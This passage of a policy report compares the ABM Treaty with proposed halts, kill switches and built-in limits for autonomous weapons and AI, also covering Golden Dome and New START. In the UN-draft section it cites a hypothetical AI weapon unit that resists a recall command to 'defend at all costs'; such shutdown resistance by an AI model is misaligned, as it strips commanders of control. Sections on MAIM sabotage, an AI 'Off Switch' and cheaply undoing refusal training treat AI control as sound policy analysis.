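Lamb and Grego's argument is also difficult to test. If Russia may be reacting to any defense the United States might someday build, almost every new Russian missile can count as a reaction. Russian planning papers would help a great deal, especially if they showed projects gaining or losing funding when American plans changed. Without them, the most likely account is that American missile defense influenced much of the design of these weapons and some of their timing, but that Russia would have modernized its main missile force anyway.

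### China's larger reaction

China had more to fear from a small defense. In 2002 it had about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland, and McNamara had once proposed a defense to neutralize a Chinese force of about that size. The American Physical Society's report counts 112 mobile intercontinental missiles in China's force and says China may be building several hundred new silos.

The interceptors on American warships may worry China more than the 44 on land. In November 2020 a ship-based interceptor destroyed a target with intercontinental range, though under very favorable conditions. The Missile Defense Agency counted 49 ships capable of missile defense in December 2023 and planned for 69 by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program*. If a first strike destroyed 80 percent of China's 112 mobile missiles, the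 remaining 22 would face 44 interceptors on land and perhaps hundreds at sea. James Miller, a former Pentagon official, warned in 2019 that China would probably enlarge its arsenal greatly in response to such missile defense plans.

The expansion has other good explanations, though. In the same example, the first strike removes 90 missiles before any interceptor fires, so China would want more missiles, and harder ones to destroy, even if the United States had no defense at all. The physicists themselves suggest that the silos could be meant to make a disarming strike harder. China is also far richer than it was in 2002, and its leaders may want an arsenal to match its standing, or one that would discourage the United States from fighting over Taiwan. The silos appeared in satellite pictures in 2021, almost two decades after the withdrawal, so the withdrawal alone probably did not set off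 the expansion.

Supporters of missile defense draw the opposite lesson from the same years, arguing that if American restraint didn't lead Russia and China to hold back, the country may as well have the protection. After 2002 the United States kept its defense small and told both countries that it was not directed at them, but they built new weapons anyway. Trump made this complaint in his order of January 2025, which states that the threat has grown over 40 years "rather than lessening."

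The argument has some force, but Washington limited its interceptors voluntarily in these years and, unlike under the 1972 treaty, could change its mind at any time. Russia and China may have built new weapons because a small defense did not matter to them, or because nothing stopped it from becoming a large one. A treaty would have distinguished between these explanations, since a binding limit would have slowed Russia and China only if the second were true.

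### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defense against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The order, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), recalls Reagan's program and the 2002 withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. It notes that official policy since then had been only to stay ahead of "rogue-nation threats" and accidental or unauthorized launches. The new policy is to defend citizens and critical infrastructure against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland." The program soon became known as Golden Dome.

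The order rejects accepted vulnerability about as plainly as any official document has. It requires a list of places to defend step by step against a "countervalue" attack, one aimed at cities and industry. It also directs the Pentagon to guarantee America's second strike and to develop ways to destroy enemy missiles before launch. A Russian planner would see a country that intended to keep its own ability to retaliate while using counterforce and missile defense to weaken Russia's.

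In April testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), the administration argued that several layers of interceptors would complicate an enemy's planning, deter it by making its attack less likely to achieve anything, and save lives if deterrence failed. General Wheeler had made nearly the same argument to Johnson in 1966. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* adds that a defense gives leaders time to think in a crisis, because they do not have to choose at once between doing nothing and striking back.

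That last benefit depends on the kind of defense. Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defense, told a House committee that interceptors in orbit would attack missiles from the moment the missiles' engines were burning. The engines of current intercontinental missiles burn for three to five minutes. In that time, satellites must detect the launch, computers must identify it as a threat, and an interceptor must travel hundreds of kilometers. The American Physical Society assumed in its calculations that such interceptors would fire almost automatically. Such a system would give leaders no time before its first shot, and it could mistakenly fire at a Chinese or Russian space launch. Lamb and Grego warn that it would turn crises into "faster, more automated, more mistake-prone events."

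### What the shield would cost and stop

When Trump presented the plan in May 2025, he said it would cost $175 billion and be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029 (PBS, 2026). The program's director, General Michael Guetlein, now puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with the capabilities called for in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

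The two figures probably describe different systems. The Pentagon has kept its design secret and refused to brief the budget office, so the office had to devise its own. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes the parts of the office's design. The most expensive is a fleet of 7,800 armed satellites, at $743 billion. On the ground, the design has 180 long-range interceptors at three sites, 192 smaller interceptors at four other sites, and 35 regional sites to protect against cruise missiles and other threats.

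The satellites could stop about ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time. That is 780 satellites per missile, or about $17 billion at $22 million per satellite, and the satellites would last only five years. If a Russian or Chinese missile and its silo cost $200 million, an attacker could add missiles for a little over one percent of the cost of the satellites needed to stop them. A defense like this would fail Paul Nitze's cost test badly. It would do better against missiles launched from different places or over several hours, because other satellites would be in range, but the attacker chooses the timing.

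*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a 1990 model that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, both supporters of space-based interceptors, used to plan a defence against missiles from Soviet silos. It finds that a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending mostly on how long the enemy missiles' engines burn. Numbers like these are no longer absurd, because launches have become far cheaper since Reagan's time and one company already has more than 10,000 satellites in orbit. But the satellites would need constant replacement, and Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

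The budget office concluded that its trillion-dollar design could handle a North Korean attack or a small Russian or Chinese one but "would be overwhelmed by a full-scale attack." The country would therefore still be vulnerable to Russia.

The Pentagon seems to have accepted something like this in practice. In September 2026 Guetlein said that the first stage would concentrate on attacks by countries such as North Korea and on a "coercive decapitation" attack, a surprise strike on the nation's leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), this was the first public account of how the Pentagon plans to carry out the order. Protecting leaders makes retaliation more certain, so it is one of the less threatening uses of a defense. Even the ABM Treaty allowed each side to defend its capital. The second stage, due by 2035,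 would rely on lasers and other new technology, and is the part Russia and China are likely to plan against.

As of November 2026, the goal for Golden Dome was a first working capability by the summer of 2028. Congress had provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, all of which was committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Twelve companies had passed ground tests of parts for space-based interceptors, and flight tests were planned for 2027. The first large tests of the whole system dealt with software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

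A lack of money may slow the program before any treaty does. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for about $17 billion through a special budget bill that the Senate majority leader thinks is unlikely to pass, and only $398 million through the normal process. Senators on the appropriations committee proposed adding $9.4 billion to the normal budget, and want an independent estimate of the total cost. In August Guetlein had warned that the effort was at risk if Congress could not agree on how to fund it. Nixon had similar trouble funding Safeguard, which helped bring about the ABM Treaty.

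### The end of New START

Russia suspended its part in New START's inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. For the first time since 1972, no agreement in force restricts the strategic missiles or missile defenses of the United States and Russia.

Russia can now add stored warheads to missiles it already has, which Lamb and Grego call the simplest answer to a missile defense. This works well against interceptors that attack warheads one at a time, but less well against satellites that hit a missile before it releases its warheads. To counter those satellites, Russia would need more missiles, or weapons that can shoot the satellites down.

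The connection between offense and defense helped the two governments reach agreement in 1972, but it now makes agreement harder. Russia has less reason to agree to a new ceiling on warheads while the United States is planning a national missile defense, and American officials can point to uncapped Russian and Chinese arsenals as a reason to build one.

### Vulnerability to China

In 2012 an advisory board to the State Department considered whether the United States should regard itself as mutually vulnerable with China. It reasoned that China was determined to keep a credible deterrent and would almost certainly have the money and skill to do so whatever Washington did. It concluded that mutual vulnerability should be "considered a fact of life for both sides."

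No American administration has publicly adopted that sentence as policy. The Obama administration came fairly close in 2010, when it named strategic stability with China as a goal, and the 2019 review's reliance on deterrence implied much the same. But both avoided the word "vulnerability." Officials have worried that Japan and other allies would take it to mean that the United States would not risk its own cities for them, and that China would feel freer to use force in Asia. Perkovich, who wants Washington to acknowledge the vulnerability, replies that China's missiles create these problems whether or not anyone admits it.

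The order of January 2025 moved American policy further from acknowledging vulnerability to China, since it calls for defeating attacks by peer rivals as well. China's forces have grown well past the size that McNamara thought a light defense could handle. The United States is probably more vulnerable to China in 2026 than it was when the board wrote its report, although its declared policy is to escape that vulnerability.

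## Proposals since 2014 for halts and built-in limits in autonomous weapons

Since 2014 a few researchers have proposed building limits and off switches into autonomous weapons, whereas missile defenses stop an enemy's weapons by force. In most of these designs the owner controls the switch, and in others a machine or a third party does. There seems to be no deployed weapon that an enemy can halt on command.

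### The codified key

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, worked out the switching rules in *Humanitarian Algorithms*. Each time a weapon sensed a target, its software would write a record, called a codified key, of the time, the target's position and behavior, whether it looked hostile, friendly or neutral, and which other targets and friendly weapons were nearby. The record would then trigger one of 14 rules, some allowing an attack and others forbidding or aborting it. If a record triggered more than one rule, the weapon would cancel any pending action and wait for a new record. In one of Musandu's examples, a missile is flying toward what appears to be a man planting a roadside bomb, and aborts when it identifies him as a toddler playing marbles.

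Under Rule 11, the weapon would work with a command center to stop attacking when hostilities end, for example when its own clock showed that a ceasefire had begun. An enemy can't jam a clock, but the clock helps only if the ceasefire was scheduled before the weapon lost contact, and a flash war would have no scheduled ceasefire. The owner would also load the timetable and run the command center, and so would control the halt.

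Musandu's Rule 8 gives the enemy a limited power to prevent an attack. If a target complied with a demand to surrender, the weapon would keep tracking it but would not attack. An enemy could not easily use this rule to halt a fleet and then sink it, because surrendering means giving up the fight, but it could fake a surrender. Musandu hoped that weapons might learn to recognize treachery but did not explain how.

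The scheme describes what a weapon should do more than how to build it, and Musandu deliberately left out the computer code. He also thought that the only way to find out whether an autonomous weapon complied with the laws of war was to capture it, take it apart and test it. A rival that wanted to rely on the ceasefire rule would have the same difficulty. Even if the rival took apart one captured drone, it would not know what software the others were running.

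### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions off. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

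The directive does not require that someone be able to stop every weapon at every moment. It has a category of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it also allows weapons outside that category. A drone with no radio link could apparently comply if its software ended the attack at a set time or place. But a supervised weapon that defends a ship or base against a sudden attack can skip a special review, while most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before deployment.

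The directive gives an adversary no way to stop a weapon. It treats outside interference as a danger and requires protection against tampering, hacking and false signals. Its wording refers to "unauthorized parties," and a rival holding an agreed halt command would be authorized. But engineers who followed these rules would spend much of their effort closing off the kind of access that such a command needs.

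The 2023 text may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the memorandum as an effort to speed up AI adoption. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a quick revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. He summarized the existing rules as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination" and can withstand manipulation by an adversary.

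*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain," the linked systems that find a target and direct an attack on it, as a weapon in its own right. If that view is right, a halt command in each drone might not be enough, because the software that chose the targets could assign them to missiles or artillery instead.

### The United Nations draft

At the United Nations, a group of government experts chaired by the Netherlands has been drafting possible elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons since 2024, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states had said they were willing to negotiate on the basis of that text. Seventy of them belong to the convention, a majority of its members. But the convention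 works by consensus, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that its 128 parties could not agree in November on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

The draft emphasizes human control, meaning control by the people who use the weapon. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, criticize the September 2024 version for assuming that operators can always intervene. They worry that an AI system might resist a shutdown command that conflicts with its mission. In their example, a unit with orders to "defend at all costs" keeps fighting when commanders try to recall it.

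This scenario is invented, and in most of today's drones a stop command seems more likely to fail because of a lost radio link. The UN debate is about whether a weapon's own side can stop it, and neither Colijn and Podar nor the states backing the draft seem to have suggested that the other side should be able to.

### Promises that are expensive to break

Patell and Guest are concerned about a deliberate attack rather than a flash war. A rival might attack if it expected a United States far ahead in AI to threaten its survival, which they call "trampling" it. To prevent that attack, the United States would need to make a promise of restraint that the rival could believe.

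Such a promise is hard to believe. The United States would make it now but have to keep it later, when it was much more powerful and had less to fear from breaking its word. Its intentions could also change, because new presidents take office and power may change the people who hold it.

A government can give itself more reason to keep a promise by making it publicly, since voters and allies would hold a betrayal against it. Political scientists call this tying hands. Patell and Guest analyze it with a simple game in which the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The United States makes a promise, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains an overwhelming advantage and decides whether to use it.

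Suppose an aggressive United States would gain 100 by trampling the rival, lose 30 by breaking the promise, and lose 40 in an early war. To avoid the war, it would make the promise and later break it, for a net gain of 70. In general, if it gains *V* by trampling the rival and loses *m* by breaking the promise, the rival is safe only when *m* is at least *V*, which is 100 in this example.

A restrained government would make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing about intentions from it. Spending a lot of money to show good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early war and would spend the money too.

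Damage to a country's reputation is probably too small a penalty to deter it from breaking a promise to an adversary. American voters might not punish a president who broke such a promise and gained from it, and a country that dominated the world would need other countries' trust less. The ABM Treaty faced a milder form of this problem in 2001, when Russia was too weak to penalize the United States for withdrawing.

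Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could make it politically harder for presidents to use force against another state by insisting that they consult it first. A requirement worded like a 2014 bill on war powers might not cover an attack by machines. That bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by machines might be shorter and involve no soldiers.

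### Removing the option

With a foreclosure guarantee, the rival would not have to trust American intentions, because trampling would no longer be an option. For example, the United States could build only AI systems that lacked certain dangerous abilities, or that refused to use them even when an operator asked.

Patell and Guest find serious problems with this. Developers do not know how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A rival would also need to know that no secret system existed elsewhere, which might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Even a system that always refused to design weapons might contribute to the science behind them, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

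Arms-control inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI, and methods for reading a neural network's workings are not yet good enough to settle disputes between experts.

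A halt command in a drone would be somewhat easier to check, since inspectors could send it and see whether the drone stopped. But they would learn only how that drone behaved on that day with that software.

### Locks, hostages and automatic penalties

The paper also sketches three more speculative mechanisms, none of which would give the rival a switch.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Who or what would decide |
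|---|---|---|
| Active shield | Keep a weapon locked until an enemy attacks | The weapon's sensors and software |
| Escrow | Make the United States forfeit valuable assets if it broke its promise | A third party holding the assets |
| Automatic degradation | Lock or destroy important American assets after an American first strike | An automatic system |

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields in 1987. Defenders have usually needed weapons that are also useful for attack, and a weapon that could fire only after aggression would avoid this problem. Patell and Guest point out that most of the American arsenal would have to work this way, or rivals would worry about the weapons that didn't. The United States would also have to show that nobody could remove the locks that keep the weapons from firing first, and that it was not building replacements without them.

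Both sides would have reasons to fool the sensors. The owner could fake an enemy attack to unlock its weapons for a first strike, and the enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would also have an incentive to negotiate for conditions it privately knew how to fake.

Active shields would do little to prevent a flash war. In the hypothetical strait scenario at the start of this report, one navy's drones mistook jamming for the start of an attack. An active shield that made the same mistake would unlock, and its owner could truthfully say it had fired only in response to apparent aggression.

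A lock based on location is simpler because the weapon only has to determine its own position. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III missile that disables itself if it enters an adversary's airspace. That would reassure the adversary but make the missile useless for retaliation against that country. The idea seems better suited to drones. If neither navy's drones could cross the middle of the strait, there would be fewer chances for provocation, and each navy could still defend its own side.

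With escrow, the United States would leave something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke the promise. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then and break the promise. So Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of AI chips in a country where Washington has little control. American users could run the chips remotely while the promise held, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke it.

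It is hard to say how much would be enough, because advanced AI might make a country so rich that it would hardly miss a sum that looks enormous today. The paper suggests that historical artifacts might work better, because AI could not make more of them. If the United States became powerful enough, it might also take its property back by force, though it would have to do so before the host destroyed it.

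Automatic degradation comes closest to a halt that a rival can trigger. In one version, a system that detected an American first strike would cut the power to important military data centers. Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent. Any participant could report a serious violation, and United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move. Iran had thus accepted a penalty that its opponents could trigger, but the penalty was economic and took weeks to take effect.

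A military version would have to work much faster, and a false alarm could be disastrous. An enemy that forged evidence of an American attack could shut down American forces and then attack them. Forging an authenticated message is probably harder than jamming a signal, but faking an attack on radar may be easier than hiding a real one. An override would protect the owner from false alarms, but it would also let an aggressive owner escape the penalty.

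Patell and Guest accept that these mechanisms are far outside normal policy. They think it very unlikely that the United States would agree today to give up so much of its sovereignty, and far from obvious that it should. They cite the coded locks on nuclear weapons as a sign that credible locks are feasible, but those locks constrain individuals and leave the military as a whole free to fire.

They are optimistic because a rival may not need to be certain. It probably doubts that AI will give anyone such an advantage, or that the United States would use it to trample others, so fairly weak reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. This argument is reasonable for governments that have months to decide whether to attack, but it is much less relevant to a flash war, in which the machines would start fighting before either government had weighed the other's promises.

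### Leaving AI projects open to sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others with AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks and in the worst case by bombing data centers. A state that expects this has less reason to try. The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction.

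Under MAIM, a rival can stop something its owner wants to keep running, but the owner has not agreed to this. A saboteur has to find a way in, can't be sure how much damage the attack will do, and may start a war. If the owner had agreed to give the rival a switch, both sides would know in advance what it did, and using it would not have to count as an attack. Under MAIM, the owner of a vulnerable data center can also fix the weakness without breaking any promise. If governments agreed to leave their data centers exposed, the arrangement would look more like the ABM Treaty, which left cities open to attack but gave neither side a switch.

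The main criticism is that the balance may not last. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it is stable only while states can see and sabotage each other's AI projects. Both conditions probably hold for now, because training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of chips. That could change if developers learned to do the same work with less equipment. Security at the projects would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and thieves but weak enough to let in foreign governments.

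Barnett and Scher also worry about escalation, since a government might respond to sabotage with force, and they rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high. They prefer an international "Off Switch," the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They rate the risk of war under that plan as low but admit that it would be difficult to carry out. These ratings are their own judgments, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants such a halt. Unlike sabotage, the Off Switch would depend on consent, but it would stop research projects rather than weapons in the middle of a battle.

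Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, wrote later in 2025 that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja did not consider whether a state could build that trust by demonstrating restraint. But the verification problems that Patell and Guest found in their own proposals partly explain why Hendrycks and Khoja are so pessimistic.

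### Suspected switches in fighter jets and chips

In early March 2025 the Trump administration temporarily stopped sending weapons and intelligence to Ukraine. European politicians and journalists then began to ask whether Washington could also disable the F-35, an American fighter jet that many European air forces fly or have ordered, and a rumor spread that the aircraft contained a "kill switch." Rasmus Jarlov, the chair of the Danish parliament's defense committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. He said he could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to deactivate Denmark's weapons.

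Nobody produced evidence of a switch. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program denied that there was one, and Belgium's chief of defense said the aircraft was not remote-controlled. But most foreign operators depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognize threats. Washington could make a fleet less useful over weeks or months by withholding these, though it could not shut the planes down in flight.

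The fear was real, but most governments did not base their purchases on it. In October 2025 Denmark announced that it would buy 16 more F-35s. It seems to have concluded that the aircraft was worth depending on the United States, or that the United States would not exploit that dependence. But the United States is Denmark's ally, and a government would presumably accept much less dependence on an enemy.

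China's dispute with the American chip designer Nvidia involved technology from a rival country. On 31 July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained such technology, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

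Members of Congress had proposed requiring exporters to verify the location of advanced chips, which gave China a reason to be suspicious of future products. But a bill about location tracking does not show that an existing chip has an off switch. Chinese officials reportedly went on to discourage companies from buying the H20. Fear may not have been their only motive, because Beijing also wanted those companies to use Chinese chips.

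In both disputes, buyers suspected a hidden switch that would have given them nothing in return. Governments might judge a mutual halt less harshly because it would be public and would give each side the same power over the other. But Nvidia's other objection would still apply. Its security chief argued that kill switches in chips would help hackers and hostile states. The Strategic Air Command had reportedly had a similar fear, that the Soviets would learn to send a destruct command.

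## How far the treaty supports a halt that a rival can trigger

The ABM Treaty gives some support to a short, mutual halt on weapons that neither side needs for retaliation, but it counts against a broader halt. The treaty made each government more confident that its missiles would work when it needed them, while a halt that a rival could trigger would make a government less confident in its own weapons.

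### The case for the analogy

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how giving up an option can strengthen the party that gives it up. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he loses $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

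The buyer's bet works as a threat, while a halt would be closer to a promise. Schelling explains promises with the example of a corporation's "right" to be sued. No company wants a lawsuit, but if nobody could sue it, few people would lend it money. Similarly, a navy that lets a rival stop its drones may find it easier to convince the rival that the drones are not there to attack.

Schelling applies similar reasoning to nuclear weapons in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960). Losing some ability to launch a surprise attack can be a good bargain if the enemy loses it too, and neither side has to trust the other. Ancient rulers who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. Two arsenals that can each destroy the other side's cities work in much the same way.

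Cameron writes that the 1972 agreements fit well with Schelling's idea of what arms control was for. In the mid-1980s, Schelling called the ABM Treaty both the "high point" and the "end point" of successful arms control (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2013). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, cites the treaty as a case of states deliberately staying vulnerable to each other.

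A halt could have the same structure, with each side giving up something nearly useless to remove a danger to both. In the example of the two navies in a strait, most of the drones are lost within twenty seconds, before either admiral has given an order. A halt would take away each navy's ability to continue a battle that nobody chose, which is worth about as little as a missile defense that could not stop a large attack.

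This is a good argument if the command stops only accidental battles. But the same command would also stop drones that their owner had good reason to use.

### Old exposure and new exposure

In 1972 American and Soviet cities were already open to attack. If the United States had refused to sign the treaty, its cities would have remained just as exposed, probably for years.

If a drone has a receiver for halt commands, a rival can stop it by sending a command instead of having to jam it, hack it or shoot it down. The owner could avoid this weakness by leaving out the receiver. The receiver makes little difference for drones that already depend on a radio link, since a rival may be able to jam them anyway, but a large one for drones that work without any link.

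A halt that a rival can trigger is harder to defend than the treaty was. Its supporters have to show that a new vulnerability brings a benefit, while the treaty's defenders only had to show that trying to escape an existing one was not worthwhile.

### Retaliation and the case against the analogy

The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that nuclear retaliation eases this dilemma. Two rivals can both have second-strike forces at the same time, and neither has to react quickly when the other builds more weapons. By limiting missile defenses, the treaty helped keep both forces effective.

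A halt on nuclear missiles would do the opposite. Interceptors can stop only some of the warheads that survive a first strike, but a destruct command might stop them all. On this point the treaty is a precedent against the halt, because giving a rival such a command would amount to giving it the nationwide defense that the treaty banned, and a far better one than anyone has built.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that Nixon's government wanted advantage as well as stability, which also makes the treaty weaker evidence than Schelling's praise suggests.

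The objection about retaliation does not apply to drones that a state could lose and still keep its second-strike force. The case for letting a rival halt such drones depends more on what happens when someone cheats.

### How long a cheated state has to respond

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else does. He illustrates it with a stag hunt, in which several hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who will starve without food today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, whereas one who has eaten well can risk waiting for the stag.

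A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do before it chooses. Jervis argues that cooperation has the best chance when a state loses little if its partner cheats but a lot if the arrangement collapses. The ABM Treaty came close to meeting these conditions. The United States could spend six years disputing the Krasnoyarsk radar because its missiles could still get through Soviet defenses throughout that time.

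A state would probably discover that its rival had cheated on a halt only in battle, and its losses would depend on the halt's design. If a navy sends a one-sided halt and the rival's drones ignore it, the navy is no worse off than without an agreement, unless it kept fewer defenses because it relied on the halt. If a mutual halt fails on one side, the honest navy's drones stop while the cheater's keep shooting, and the honest navy could lose its fleet before anyone can complain. A mutual halt is therefore worse protection than a one-sided halt against a rival who has secretly disabled its receivers, though it is better protection against one who sends the command in order to attack.

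### Rules for wartime and checks on software

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth look at past attempts at arms control to see what might work for AI. They argue that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States want a limit more when the weapon seems cruel or destabilizing and less when it is useful in battle, and usefulness matters most. A limit is easier to sustain when the rules are clear, states can follow them and check on each other, and only a few states have to agree.

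The ABM Treaty's rules were complicated, which usually makes arms control less likely to succeed. But it helped that only two countries had to agree and that the rules covered what they built in peacetime. Rules about how to use weapons in war have a worse record. Early in the twentieth century, governments tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. They showed some restraint at first, but abandoned it when war made the limits hard to keep.

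A halt would apply in wartime, so the owner would have to leave the receivers working even while it was losing. NATO would not let Russian officers block an interceptor launch even in peacetime planning, so few governments seem likely to tolerate such a rule in battle.

Checking compliance would also be much harder than it was under the treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than 50 years of international experience and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements. But much of that experience involved objects that inspectors or satellites could see, whereas a drone that obeys a halt looks exactly like one that doesn't. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state could change its software after inspectors left, much faster than it could build missiles.

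They suggest two remedies: inspectors could monitor the software continuously, or engineers could write the code permanently into a chip. But an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could set off the monitors and convince the rival that the owner was cheating. A permanent chip would prevent secret changes, but also keep the owner from quickly repairing a flaw that hackers had found. Either kind of inspection might also show the rival how to defeat the drone.

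Scharre and Lamberth also suggest rules about behavior that others can observe, such as how uncrewed ships should act near other vessels. A rival could test a halt in this way by sending the command on a random day and watching whether the drones stop. Suppose 20 of a navy's 200 drones secretly ignore the halt. A test of 10 drones picked at random would catch at least one of them about two times in three, and repeated tests would almost certainly expose the cheating. But software that obeyed the command in peacetime and ignored it once shooting began would pass every test. The navy could also build other drones with no receiver, which is the problem of replacement weapons that Patell and Guest raise about active shields.

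### Outsiders

Third parties were a problem for the treaty too, because it left both countries without a national defense against states that hadn't signed it. But that problem grew slowly, as North Korea developed missiles, and Washington had years to debate it. An outsider who stole or forged a halt command, by contrast, could freeze a fleet in seconds.

The outsider might also want to start a war, and a forged halt would make it easier to provoke one. If a navy's drones suddenly froze during a crisis, its officers would probably blame the rival that was supposed to hold the halt command. In 1960 Schelling listed dangers that the Americans and the Soviets had a common interest in avoiding, including being provoked into war by a third party.

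Changing how the halt works would change this weakness but not remove it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop AI development by withholding them. Drones could likewise need regular permission from the rival to keep operating. The owner could not defeat that halt by blocking the signal, but anyone with a strong enough jammer could stop the fleet. If the drones instead stop only when they receive a command, a jammer can't stop the fleet but can block a genuine halt command.

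Including more than two countries would also complicate the arrangement. Five countries form ten pairs of rivals instead of one, and each country has to decide whether its drones should obey halt commands from all four of the others. If an American drone near Taiwan obeyed Russian halt commands, Russia would have influence over a crisis between the United States and China.

### Leaving

The treaty's six months' notice worked because a national missile defense takes years to build. Finke uses similar reasoning to choose a notice period for an agreement limiting AI development. The signatories need enough time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts building a large data center. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods among 86 international agreements in an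 earlier study.

The notice period for a halt should depend on how long the rival needs to stop relying on it. A navy that sent half its ships elsewhere because it trusted the halt might need several weeks to bring them back. But the other navy could delete the halt much faster, and a government that expected war next week would be tempted to do so without notice. Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors.

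Building the halt into the hardware would help here. If a navy had to open every drone and replace a part, abandoning the halt would take longer and the rival would be more likely to notice. Schelling gives an extreme version of this solution, in which two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless.

### A rule for deciding whether a halt pays

A simple rule shows how these considerations fit together. It is only illustrative, and the numbers below are invented. A halt pays if

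*a* × *s* × *L* > (*m* + *f*) × *G*

On the left, *a* is the chance of unwanted escalation in each crisis, *s* is the share of those escalations the halt stops, and *L* is the loss avoided each time it does. On the right, *m* is the chance in each crisis that the rival sends the halt in order to attack, *f* is the chance that a fault or an outsider triggers it, and *G* is the owner's loss when either happens.

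Suppose *a* is 0.02, *s* is 0.5 and *L* is 1,000, so the expected benefit is 10 per crisis. If *m* is 0.05 and *f* is 0.01, a wrongful halt happens in 6 percent of crises. With *G* at 100, the expected loss from wrongful halts is 6, so the halt is worthwhile. With *G* at 300, the loss is 18, which exceeds the benefit. The halt breaks even when *G* is 10 divided by 0.06, or about 167.

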